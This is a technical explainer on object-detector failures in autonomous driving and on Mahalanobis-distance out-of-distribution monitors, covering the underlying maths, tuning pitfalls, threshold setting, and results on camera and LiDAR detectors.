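A detector that works in Phoenix may do worse in Shanghai, where the vehicles, signs and cameras are different. CODA gives a rough idea of how much worse: RetinaNet's recall on common classes was 13 to 23 points lower there than on test images from the dataset it was trained on, depending on the dataset. But CODA deliberately includes odd-looking examples of those classes, so the change of place can't account for the whole drop.

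The detector trained on SODA10M lost 22 points, even though SODA10M and about three-quarters of CODA's objects come from Chinese cities. The detector trained on Waymo's American data lost 23. This suggests that the objects' unusual appearance mattered more than the country, although the cameras also differed. A cleaner experiment would compare ordinary cars and pedestrians recorded with the same sensors in two places.

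Some of the performance loss in such tests can come from the scoring. For example, a LiDAR detector trained on small cars might place a box 4.0 metres long, 1.7 wide and 1.5 high entirely inside the outline of a car measuring 4.8 by 2.0 by 1.7 metres. The volumes are 10.2 and 16.3 cubic metres, so the IoU is 0.63. The car would count as missed under KITTI, which requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, but as found under nuScenes' centre-distance rule.

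The datasets also have different class lists. BDD100K has a "rider" class, while Waymo has a "cyclist" class and doesn't separate trucks from cars. Li and colleagues had to merge several vehicle classes before they could compare the detectors.

### Children and adults

Detectors also make many errors on familiar objects in ordinary conditions. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li et al., 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, including BDD100K, using the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. Annotators labeled 20,115 pedestrians in the images as adults or children. In the paper's revised version, the detectors miss children about 20 percentage points more often than adults on average.

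The gap appears in every detector. The table gives results for six of them, from a check that used all the children and a random 80% of the adults. MGAN and PRNet are specialised pedestrian detectors.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% |
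| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% |

Reducing the adult sample further, to 20%, made little difference, so the larger number of adults in the test is unlikely to have caused the gap. This test doesn't show what would happen if the detectors were trained on more images of children.

Size is probably an important cause, as it is with distant pedestrians. A 1.1-metre child at 20 metres appears about as tall in a camera image as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. In the study, both the children and the missed pedestrians tended to have small boxes. But that is only a correlation, and a proper test would compare children and adults whose boxes are equally tall. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) uses box height in this way to study eight detectors, but it focuses on differences in pose and on partly hidden pedestrians.

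These errors are awkward for a monitor based on unfamiliarity, because children belong to a known class and often appear in ordinary street scenes.

The original 2023 version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* also reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. News outlets repeated this finding widely. The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) classifies it as an AI incident, but notes that car companies don't use exactly the same software as the study.

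Two detectors produced nearly all of that gap. YOLOX missed 38.8% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 8.1% of light-skinned ones, and RetinaNet showed a similar difference. The other six detectors had an average gap of about 0.2 percentage points. In the revised version, YOLOX misses between 2% and 5% of dark-skinned pedestrians, depending on the contrast of the image. The average gap across all eight detectors is below one percentage point at every contrast level, and its direction varies. The revised data therefore don't support the claim that made headlines, but the result for children still holds.

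The revised version still reports that detectors miss women more often than men at night. The original put that difference at 3.5 points.

Some of the subgroup comparisons use very few people. In rain, the miss rates for children are 25%, 30%, 40%, 65% and 75%, all multiples of five, which suggests a sample of about 20 children. If a detector misses 6 out of 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. This small sample may be why the paper finds that the age gap is no longer significant in rain for some detectors.

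### When does a missed box matter?

These scores treat each frame separately, but a car sees the same object in many frames. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, observed that detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved, and that a tracker can often follow it through the missed frames. If a detector missed an object in 30% of frames, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in five consecutive frames would be only 0.24%.

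Misses in consecutive frames are not independent, because a network that has learned to ignore a traffic cone will probably ignore it in the next frame too. A tracker also needs an initial detection to start from. Ramanagopal and colleagues give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway that the detector finds ten frames late, perhaps after a collision. At ten frames a second, that delay lasts one second, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres.

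A different sensor may find objects that the detector missed. When Li and colleagues tested their LiDAR-based search on the KITTI part of CODA, it found 45% of the large hazards at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while Faster R-CNN found 8%. The search looks for anything solid that stands above the road, without having to identify it.

Many misses would not change what the car does. Recall counts a pedestrian standing far behind the car the same as one stepping out in front of it. Planning KL-divergence (PKL) instead weights errors by their effect on the car's plan. It runs the same planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. Each run gives probabilities for where the car will go next, and PKL measures the difference between them. For a single moment, the formula is

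PKL = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where x ranges over the possible positions of the car, p is the planner's probability given the true objects, and q is its probability given the detected ones. The full metric adds up these values over the next few seconds.

For example, a planner that can only brake or continue might brake with probability 0.95 when a pedestrian is ahead. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 0.05, and the PKL is 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.95), or about 2.65. If the detector instead misses someone on a distant pavement, the probability of braking might change only from 0.05 to 0.04, which gives a PKL of about 0.001. Each case is one missed pedestrian when calculating recall, but the PKL is about 2,000 times higher for the miss in front of the car. A false pedestrian detection that makes the car brake also produces a high PKL.

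The result depends on the planner, though. If the planner gives too little weight to cyclists, missed cyclists will look harmless. PKL also requires the true positions of all objects, so engineers can use it to evaluate a detector or monitor afterwards, but a car can't compute it on the road.

No metric can show how a detector handles dangerous situations that are missing from the data. Li and colleagues kept 1,057 of ONCE's million scenes, or about 0.1%. A detector could miss the hazard in all 1,057, and its score on the full dataset would hardly change.

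## What is the Mahalanobis distance, and how does it become a monitor?

The Mahalanobis distance is appealing partly because it needs examples only of normal data, and no test set contains every hazard. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, after work on comparing skulls by their measurements.

### The formula

The squared distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

- x is the feature vector being checked.
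- μ is the mean of the training feature vectors, so x − μ is the deviation from the mean in each feature.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication produces a single number.
- Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature (the average squared deviation from its mean), and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together.
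- Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of that matrix. Multiplying by it is the equivalent of dividing by the variance.

With a single feature, d is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features with a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, because the first feature often differs from its mean by 2 and the second almost never does.

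If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their squared distances follow the chi-squared distribution. With two features, 95% of normal points have a squared distance below 5.99. A monitor with that cutoff accepts (2, 0) and rejects (0, 2).

The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between features. If two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both one standard deviation from the mean in each feature, but the squared distance is 1.1 for the first and 10 for the second, because the second goes against the correlation.

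A monitor that checks each feature separately would accept both points. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Audi present such a monitor in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. It raises an alarm when too many features fall outside their normal ranges. They suggest the Mahalanobis distance as a natural next step because it uses the correlations between features.

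With hundreds of features, the distance is easier to understand if we rotate the axes until the correlations vanish. The squared distance is then the sum, over the new axes, of the squared deviation along each axis divided by the variance along it. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that the directions with the least variance therefore get the most weight. A tiny change in such a direction can trigger an alarm even if the detector's final layer hardly uses that direction.

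### Unfamiliar is not the same as ambiguous

The example now includes a second class with the same spread, centred on (8, 0). The monitor uses the distance to the nearer class. The last column shows the confidence of an ideal classifier for two equally common Gaussian classes.

| Point | Squared distance to class A | Squared distance to class B | Monitor | Highest class confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
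| (2, 0) | 1 | 9 | accepts | 0.98 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 32 | rejects | 0.9997 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | accepts | 0.50 |
| (20, 0) | 100 | 36 | rejects | above 0.9999 |

The point (4, 0) is halfway between the classes, so the classifier has no basis for choosing between them. The monitor still accepts the point, because about 14% of each class's own points lie at least that far from their mean. If class A is "pedestrian" and class B is "cyclist", the detector could easily choose the wrong label without an alarm. The distance measures how unfamiliar a point is, but it doesn't measure doubt between classes. Confidence reflects that doubt but can be high for unfamiliar points, as with object B earlier and at (20, 0), where it is almost 1.

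### Why assume Gaussian classes?

The confidences in the table come from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an old classification method. It treats each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean μ_c, and gives all the clouds the same covariance. The score for class c is

−½ (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c) + ln β_c,

where β_c is the share of the data that belongs to the class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying out the score gives

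−½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + ln β_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax. The rest is a set of weights multiplied by x, plus a constant, which is what the last layer of an ordinary softmax classifier computes.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built their monitor on this equivalence in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Since Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, they suggested that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also be Gaussian. The distance can add information to the softmax output because it includes the term that cancels in the softmax, which is part of what measures how far x is from the training data.

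The argument doesn't work in reverse, though, because a softmax classifier can also be trained on features that aren't Gaussian. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019), Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its outputs for the two digits formed clouds with clearly different shapes. They add that the argument could apply only to the final layer, whereas Lee and colleagues also use earlier ones.

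Lee and colleagues checked their assumption by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean, which was about as accurate as softmax on three image datasets. This is good evidence that the classes form separate clusters, but alarms depend on the outer edges of those clusters, which classification accuracy barely tests.

### The 2018 method

The full method has six steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and collect feature vectors for each class at several layers. Averaging each feature over all positions in the image keeps the vectors short.
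2. At each layer, calculate the mean of every class. Subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class, and estimate one shared covariance matrix from all these deviations.
3. For a new image, calculate the squared distance to every class mean and find the nearest class.
4. Change each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction reduces that distance, then measure the distance again.
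5. Combine the distances from the different layers in a weighted sum. Logistic regression, a simple method for separating two groups, sets the weights using examples of normal and abnormal images.
6. Raise an alarm if the combined result is beyond a threshold.

Subtracting the class means in step 2 is important. In the two-class example, a single cloud fitted to all the data would have its mean at (4, 0), so points in the gap between the classes would be scored as the most normal.

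Step 4 makes every image seem more normal, but it widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images because the distances of familiar ones tend to shrink more. The new image is x − ε · sign(∇d²), where x is now the image itself and ∇d² describes how the squared distance responds to each pixel. An earlier monitor called ODIN used the same technique with softmax confidence.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, not object detectors. The table shows results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with photos of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

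| Monitor | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax confidence | 0.899 | 68% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 0.939 | 45% |
| With changed pixels | 0.983 | 8% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 9% |
| With both | 0.991 | 4% |

The full method beat ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, training data and unfamiliar data, and it became a standard baseline. But the distance alone did much worse than ODIN here. The largest gains came from changing the pixels and using extra layers, and both steps have settings that someone must choose.

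### What tuning does to the results

For the main results, Lee and colleagues chose those settings using images from the same unfamiliar dataset they tested on. The monitor in the table was therefore tuned on some images of house numbers and tested on others, which engineers can't do for an object they haven't thought of.

Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are normal images altered slightly to fool the network. The next table shows how this changed the FPR95 for one of their networks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and LSUN contains photos of scenes.

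| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Tuned on the same kind of unfamiliar image | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 4% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 1% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 8% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 9% | 43% |

They say that the method maintains its performance when tuned without OOD examples. That is a fair description of the LSUN result with the CIFAR-10 network, but not of either CIFAR-100 result. The method still beat ODIN in every case when both were tuned this way.

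Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, note that the original method uses different layer weights and a different ε for each OOD dataset. Their alternative gives every layer the same weight and chooses ε using only normal images. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) also reports that the monitor's AUROC depends on the OOD dataset used to tune it.

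Even with OOD examples, the ranking of methods can change with the amount of training data. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), the tuned Mahalanobis monitor beat tuned ODIN on 11 of 16 dataset pairs with one amount of training data but only 6 of 16 with another.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show that the choice of tuning data can still change the ranking of recent monitors. They propose holding back some of the known classes, training copies of the network without them, and tuning the monitor to flag the held-back classes. For monitors with many settings, this worked better than tuning on noise or adversarial images, and for those with few, it worked about as well.

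This takes a lot of compute because it requires extra training runs. With an object detector, engineers would also have to remove the images that contain the held-back classes. If they removed only the labels, the detector would learn to treat those objects as background, like the unlabelled traffic cones.

Many researchers now avoid the problem by leaving out steps 4 and 5. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that the field has moved to using only the features just before the final class scores, which leaves only the threshold to tune. *MahaVar* (2026) also describes the method in this form.

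The simpler version's results vary widely between classifiers. Across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet classifiers, its FPR95 ranged from 19.7% to 95.5% and averaged 42.5%, compared with an average of 52.7% for softmax confidence. Normalised and relative variants of the distance do better on average.

In *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025) report that the simple version had an AUROC of 0.69 when distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from clearly different ones, and 0.59 when the other images were similar. Softmax confidence scored 0.79 and 0.80 on the same two tests. Lee and colleagues (2018) had reported about 0.98 for their tuned CIFAR-100 monitor. The networks and some of the test images differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap, but the 2018 figures are a poor guide to how well an untuned monitor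 will perform.

### One covariance or one per class?

A shared covariance assumes that all classes vary in the same way. In a driving detector, pedestrians would have to vary in the same directions, and by the same amounts, as buses. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found larger differences than chance would produce.

The obvious alternative is a separate covariance for each class, but the distance alone is then misleading. Suppose there is a single feature, with a variance of 1 in class A and 100 in class B. A point 2 units from A's mean and 5 from B's has squared distances of 4 and 0.25, so B appears much closer, even though B is spread so thinly that the point is more typical of A. Ahuja and colleagues correct for this by adding the logarithm of the covariance's determinant, a measure of the cloud's volume. The totals are 4 for A and 4.86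 for B, so A, with the lower value, is the better match.

Separate covariances helped most in the earlier layers. In one of Ahuja and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, using separate covariances raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.51 to 0.78 at the earliest layer tested. At the layer nearest the output, the shared covariance was slightly better, at 0.77 against 0.75. However, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) finds separate Gaussians appropriate only for the features just before the class scores.

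They also need far more data. If the feature vectors contain 1,024 numbers and there are only 800 examples of a rare class, its covariance matrix has no inverse, so the distance can't be computed. Ahuja and colleagues reduced the number of features with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions with the most variance. Keeping 99.5% of the variance sometimes removed as many as 90% of the dimensions. This makes the calculation stable, but the monitor can't respond to unusual changes in the discarded directions.

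Separate covariances can also do worse when classes have only just enough data to estimate them. Linderman and colleagues gave each class its own full covariance, pulled towards the shared one. This beat the shared covariance on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its AUROC for similar images was 0.71, against 0.79 for the shared covariance. They attribute this to overfitting, where the estimate reflects chance patterns in the training sample. A simpler model that allowed each class its own variances but ignored correlations reached 0.81. A shared covariance is therefore a reasonable default when some classes are rare, even though the classes don't actually have the same covariance.

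### What the car has to store and compute

Once engineers have calculated the means and the covariance, the vehicle doesn't have to store the training images. With ten classes and 1,024 features, the means contain 10,240 numbers and the inverse covariance contains about a million, which together take up about 4 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Using a separate covariance for each class would take about 42 megabytes.

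Engineers can also prepare a matrix W that rescales the features so that ordinary distance equals Mahalanobis distance. The car multiplies each feature vector by W once, which takes about a million multiplications, and compares the result with the ten rescaled means. For 300 regions in a frame, this comes to about 300 million multiplications, while a large detector needs billions.

Changing the pixels takes much more computation. The computer must work backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects the distance, then run the network again on the altered image. Lee and colleagues do this separately for every layer, so a monitor that uses four layers needs four backward passes and four extra forward passes. A camera running at 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds for all the processing of each frame.

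### Setting the threshold

The chi-squared table, which gave the cutoff of 5.99 in the two-feature example, is a bad way to set a threshold for a real network. With 1,024 Gaussian features, the average squared distance is 1,024 and the 95% cutoff is about 1,100, only 7% higher. If the variances of real features are 10% larger than estimated, the average rises to 1,126 and the monitor rejects about 70% of normal inputs instead of 5%. With two features, the same error would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 6.6%.

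Real features also have more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Müller and Hein found this in several networks, although one had features that were close to Gaussian. The distribution changes further when the monitor uses the nearest of several classes, alters the pixels or combines layers, so the table no longer applies.

Engineers usually set the threshold by measuring distances on held-out data, meaning normal images that were not used to train the network or estimate the covariance. With 10,000 such images, they can sort the distances from smallest to largest and put the threshold at the 9,500th, so that 95% pass. Training images are a poor substitute because the network has adapted to them, so their distances are likely to be too small.

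Monitors that use several layers differ in how they set thresholds. Lee and colleagues apply one threshold to the weighted sum, whereas Hashemi and colleagues give each layer its own threshold and raise an alarm if any layer fails. On handwritten digits, going from one late layer to four layers raised their detection rate from 73.5% to 80.0%, but also raised their false-alarm rate from 6.4% to 9.8%.

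Researchers conventionally compare monitors at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, but this would cause far too many false alarms in a car. At 30 frames a second, rejecting 5% of normal frames means an average of 90 false alarms a minute. Accepting 99.99% would reduce this to about one every five and a half minutes, but estimating that threshold takes far more than 10,000 held-out normal frames, because on average only one frame in 10,000 would exceed it. Consecutive video frames are also nearly identical, so the 108,000 frames from an hour of driving amount to far fewer independent samples.

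## How is the distance attached to a detector, and what did tests on driving data find?

An image classifier gives one label per image, so a monitor needs only one feature vector and one distance. But a detector may output dozens of boxes per frame, and most of its feature map covers road, buildings and sky. Engineers must therefore choose what to score, which features to use and which class mean to compare them with. Each choice affects which failures the monitor can catch.

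### Frames, boxes or pixels

A score for the whole frame suits problems that affect the whole image, such as fog or a new camera, but a single small object barely changes the score.

A score for each box can flag one wrong label without flagging the rest of the frame. Computing it requires features specific to that box, which some detectors don't provide. Montoya and colleagues computed such scores for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR but couldn't use feature-based monitors on YOLOv8, because it has no final set of features for each predicted object. Box scores also can't flag an object the detector missed, because that object has no box.

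Pixel scores come from semantic segmentation networks, which give every pixel a class instead of drawing boxes, so every part of the image gets a score, including places where a detector would have found nothing. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024) does the same for individual LiDAR points. Its method flags a point if the squared distance exceeds the 97.5% chi-squared cutoff, which is only reliable if the features are Gaussian. Results for segmentation networks are useful evidence about the distance, but they don't show how well it would work on a box detector.

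### Which features to use

Faster R-CNN already computes a feature vector for every region it classifies. LiDAR detectors such as PointPillars have a top-down grid of features instead, so the monitor has to find the part of the grid that belongs to each box.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) use the reference boxes that PointPillars places at every grid position. For each final box, their monitor takes the feature vector at the position of the reference box that produced it. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) use CenterPoint, which has no reference boxes. They take the features at the centre of the predicted box, interpolating between the nearest grid positions.

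Using a single position is fast and excludes most features of neighbouring objects. The features there may describe the middle of a lorry better than its ends, although later layers also carry information from surrounding positions.

Performance also depends on which layer the monitor uses. Huang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance worked much better on the final backbone features than on the class scores. Kösel and colleagues tested several layers with a different monitor, a small trained classifier, and its FPR95 was 56% with the earliest layers and 37% with the last layer before the detector's outputs. Both results support using features from late in the network but before the class scores. This makes sense because early layers describe surfaces and edges that known and unknown objects share, while the class scores keep only what helps to choose between known classes.

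### Which class mean?

The monitor can compare a box with the nearest class mean or with the mean of the class the detector predicted. The two are usually the same.

In the earlier two-class example, let class A at (0, 0) be "pedestrian" and class B at (8, 0) be "cyclist". Suppose the detector labels a box with feature vector (1, 0) "cyclist". The squared distance is 0.25 to the pedestrian mean and 12.25 to the cyclist mean. With a cutoff of 5.99, a monitor that measures distance to the nearest mean accepts the box, while one that measures distance to the predicted class's mean rejects it.

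Using the predicted class can therefore catch some confusions between known classes. But an alarm then no longer means the object is unfamiliar, which matters if the car is supposed to respond differently to unknown objects.

In *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) scored each box by its best-matching class. They found that when this class differed from the detector's label, the detection was wrong in 75% to 97% of cases. A monitor could use that disagreement as a separate warning, but they left this for future work.

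### Monitors that score the whole frame

The Gaussian monitor that Hashemi and colleagues built for classifiers has a normal range for each feature in each class. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to PolyYolo, a detector based on YOLO. The adapted monitor does not separate the ranges by class. A pedestrian affects only a few of the features in a frame, and which ones depends on where the pedestrian stands, so a feature's range for the pedestrian class would mostly reflect the surrounding street.

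The new monitor works as follows:

1. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each feature over 500 training images from Cityscapes, and sets a normal range of about two standard deviations either side of the mean.
2. For a new frame, it finds the share of features outside their ranges.
3. It compares this share with the shares for 100 other Cityscapes images. If no more than about 5% of those images are at least as unusual, it raises an alarm.

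This monitor, like the original, doesn't use the Mahalanobis distance, but it tests the same idea, that unfamiliar frames produce unusual features. The table shows results for the last layer before the output, with 100 frames per row.

| Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Cityscapes images | 3 |
| Weak random noise (variance 0.02) | 7 |
| Medium random noise (0.04) | 91 |
| Strong random noise (0.06) | 100 |
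| Weakest adversarial change | 65 |
| Strongest adversarial change | 100 |
| KITTI | 100 |
| A2D2, a German driving dataset from Audi | 100 |

The monitor accepted 93 of the 100 frames with weak noise. This is worrying because even weak noise makes PolyYolo miss many objects in the example image that Hashemi and colleagues show, although the detector still finds the large ones.

The KITTI result looks perfect as a test of recognising another dataset, but the experiment doesn't measure how many objects PolyYolo missed there. KITTI also shows German streets in daylight, and a test described below shows that segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes work fairly well on it. If PolyYolo does too, many of those 100 alarms were false alarms for a driver, who needs to know when the detector is failing. The monitor may have been reacting to the camera or to KITTI's much wider images.

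Chen and Wang (2025) ran a more recent frame-level test on simulated streets. Their master's thesis with Volvo Cars, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, used YOLOv5 trained on images from the driving simulator CARLA. Their monitor measures how far a frame's backbone features are from the centre of the training data. They chose ordinary (Euclidean) distance over the Mahalanobis distance because it is simpler and faster.

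Frames from the training town had distances of about 180 to 200, those from other simulated towns about 220 to 260, and unrelated pictures, such as animals, about 260 to 280. Chen and Wang suggest a threshold of about 240, which would reject some of the other towns' frames.

They also found that detection quality, measured by IoU, fell steadily as the distance rose. A distance monitor depends on this relationship, but they produced it by adding increasing amounts of noise to the images. Noise both increases the distance and harms the detector, so quality was bound to fall as the distance rose. A harder test would compare frames with naturally different distances, such as an unfamiliar scene with easily detected objects and a familiar scene with a half-hidden child. They didn't test the monitor on real roads.

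### Scoring boxes in camera images

Du and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance as a baseline when they tested VOS. They applied it to each box from a Faster R-CNN trained on either BDD100K's driving images or PASCAL VOC's everyday photos. The unfamiliar images came from COCO and OpenImages, two large photo collections. The table compares the distance with softmax confidence.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, distance | AUROC, confidence | FPR95, distance | FPR95, confidence |
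|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | COCO | 0.85 | 0.76 | 58% | 81% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 0.87 | 0.77 | 60% | 79% |
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 0.59 | 0.83 | 96% | 71% |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 0.57 | 0.82 | 96% | 73% |

For the driving detector, the distance is clearly better than confidence. For the general detector, it is only slightly better than guessing.

One likely reason is that the unfamiliar images are everyday photos, which look nothing like dashcam footage. A monitor for the BDD100K detector can therefore do well by detecting that an image isn't a road scene. The PASCAL VOC detector's unfamiliar photos are similar to its training photos, so the distance has to respond to the unknown objects themselves. The two detectors also have different classes, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation. But a car will encounter most unknown objects on roads, so the BDD100K result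 may be too optimistic.

In 2025, Montoya and colleagues found another problem with this test. It counts every box on the unfamiliar images as an error, even though some of the images contain people, whom both detectors were trained to find. The researchers removed those images, tested more detectors and measured how many of the labelled unknown objects each type of monitor identified.

Monitors that use features also outperformed those that use class scores on detectors trained on BDD100K driving data, identifying about 9% of the unknown objects compared with about 3%. The 9% is an average over several methods, including the Mahalanobis distance, which could do better or worse on its own. More than 90% of the unknown objects still went unidentified, largely because the detector put no box on them. AUROC doesn't reflect these misses because it includes only objects that have boxes.

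### Several Gaussians per class

Miller and colleagues' monitor, GMM-Det, changes both the detector and the statistical model. It uses the vector of raw class scores for each box, before the softmax. Training adds a penalty that tightens each class's cluster by pulling these vectors towards a fixed point for the class. This point has a positive value for the correct class and negative values of the same size for all the others.

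GMM-Det then fits a Gaussian mixture model to each class, which is a weighted sum of several Gaussians. The probability density for class c is

p_c(s) = Σ_j π_j · N(s; μ_j, Σ_j),

where s is the vector of class scores, N is a Gaussian with mean μ_j and covariance Σ_j, and π_j is its weight. If the density is too low for every class, the monitor rejects the box. With one Gaussian, taking the logarithm gives minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a correction for the volume of the cloud.

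Fitting several Gaussians to a class helps if its features form more than one cluster. For example, suppose buses seen from the front have a feature value near −3 and those seen from the side near 3, each with a variance of 1. A single Gaussian for both has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, so 0 is the most typical value under it, although hardly any bus has that value. In a mixture with one Gaussian per cluster, 0 is three standard deviations from either mean.

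Miller and colleagues tested GMM-Det on everyday photos and on images from a humanoid robot, not on driving data. They removed some classes from the training images and measured how often the detector mislabelled objects from those classes in the test images. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN at a threshold that lets through 5% of these errors.

| Test data | Correct boxes kept by GMM-Det | Correct boxes kept using softmax entropy |
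|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 70% | 49% |
| COCO | 70% | 60% |
| Robot images | 55% | 33% |

Entropy is low when the softmax scores favour one class and high when they are spread over many. GMM-Det outperforms entropy on all three datasets and adds about 3 milliseconds per frame. An ensemble, which runs five separately trained detectors and combines their outputs, adds about 173 milliseconds and keeps fewer correct boxes. GMM-Det still rejects three in ten correct boxes on the photo datasets. A car that deleted rejected boxes would miss many real pedestrians, so it would have to treat each rejected box as an object of uncertain class.

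Part of the gain comes from the more flexible model. When Miller and colleagues replaced the mixture with one spherical Gaussian per class, performance dropped considerably. A spherical Gaussian ignores correlations and gives every direction the same variance, so this test doesn't directly compare the mixture with the Mahalanobis distance. Engineers can't add the full version of GMM-Det to a detector that is already trained, because it uses an extra penalty during training.

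### Objects pasted into LiDAR scans

Huang and colleagues' study is the most direct test of the Mahalanobis distance on a driving detector here. They trained PointPillars to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI's LiDAR scans, then inserted unknown objects from four sources:

- simulated objects from CARLA
- objects that are labelled in KITTI but ignored in its standard test
- roadside objects in KITTI that PointPillars had mistaken for pedestrians, such as bike racks, potted plants and signs
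- unusual vehicles from Waymo, including scooters and excavators.

Each object stayed at its original distance from the sensor, so that it had a realistic number of points, but was placed in a random direction. An object was included only if PointPillars put a box on it with a confidence above 0.3, so the test leaves out every unknown object that the detector missed.

The table shows the AUROC for separating the inserted objects from ordinary ones, averaged over three runs. A normalizing flow is a network that learns to transform the training features into a simple distribution. It can then estimate how common any feature vector is without assuming that the features are Gaussian.

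| Monitor | All objects | Simulated | Ignored in KITTI | Mistaken for pedestrians | Unusual vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Softmax entropy (with dropout) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The entropy row averages the detector's output over several runs, with some of its features randomly switched off each time.

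Overall, the Mahalanobis distance performs worse than the detector's confidence. Its FPR95 is 51%, compared with 34% for confidence and 27% for the flow. By object type, confidence does best on the simulated and ignored objects, the flow does best on the roadside objects, and the Mahalanobis distance has the highest AUROC on the unusual vehicles. Huang and colleagues suggest combining methods but didn't test a combination.

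The roadside objects are the most realistic group, since they are real mistakes by this type of detector in the same dataset. The Mahalanobis distance does worse on them than on any other group. The flow scores 0.92 on them using features from the same layer, so those features contain information that separates a bike rack, for example, from a pedestrian. The Gaussian model doesn't capture this difference, for reasons the next section examines.

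These scores slightly overstate how well the feature-based monitors perform, because Huang and colleagues report whichever layer gave the best result. The test also can't show how well the distance can be used to detect errors on familiar objects, since every inserted object is both unfamiliar and mislabelled.

### Rare objects in real scans

Kösel and colleagues criticize the use of pasted objects. A pasted object doesn't block the laser beams, so it lacks the empty "shadow" that a real object leaves behind it. Its reflections can also differ in strength from the rest of the scan, although Huang and colleagues tried to adjust for this. A monitor might detect these traces of editing instead of the object's unfamiliarity.

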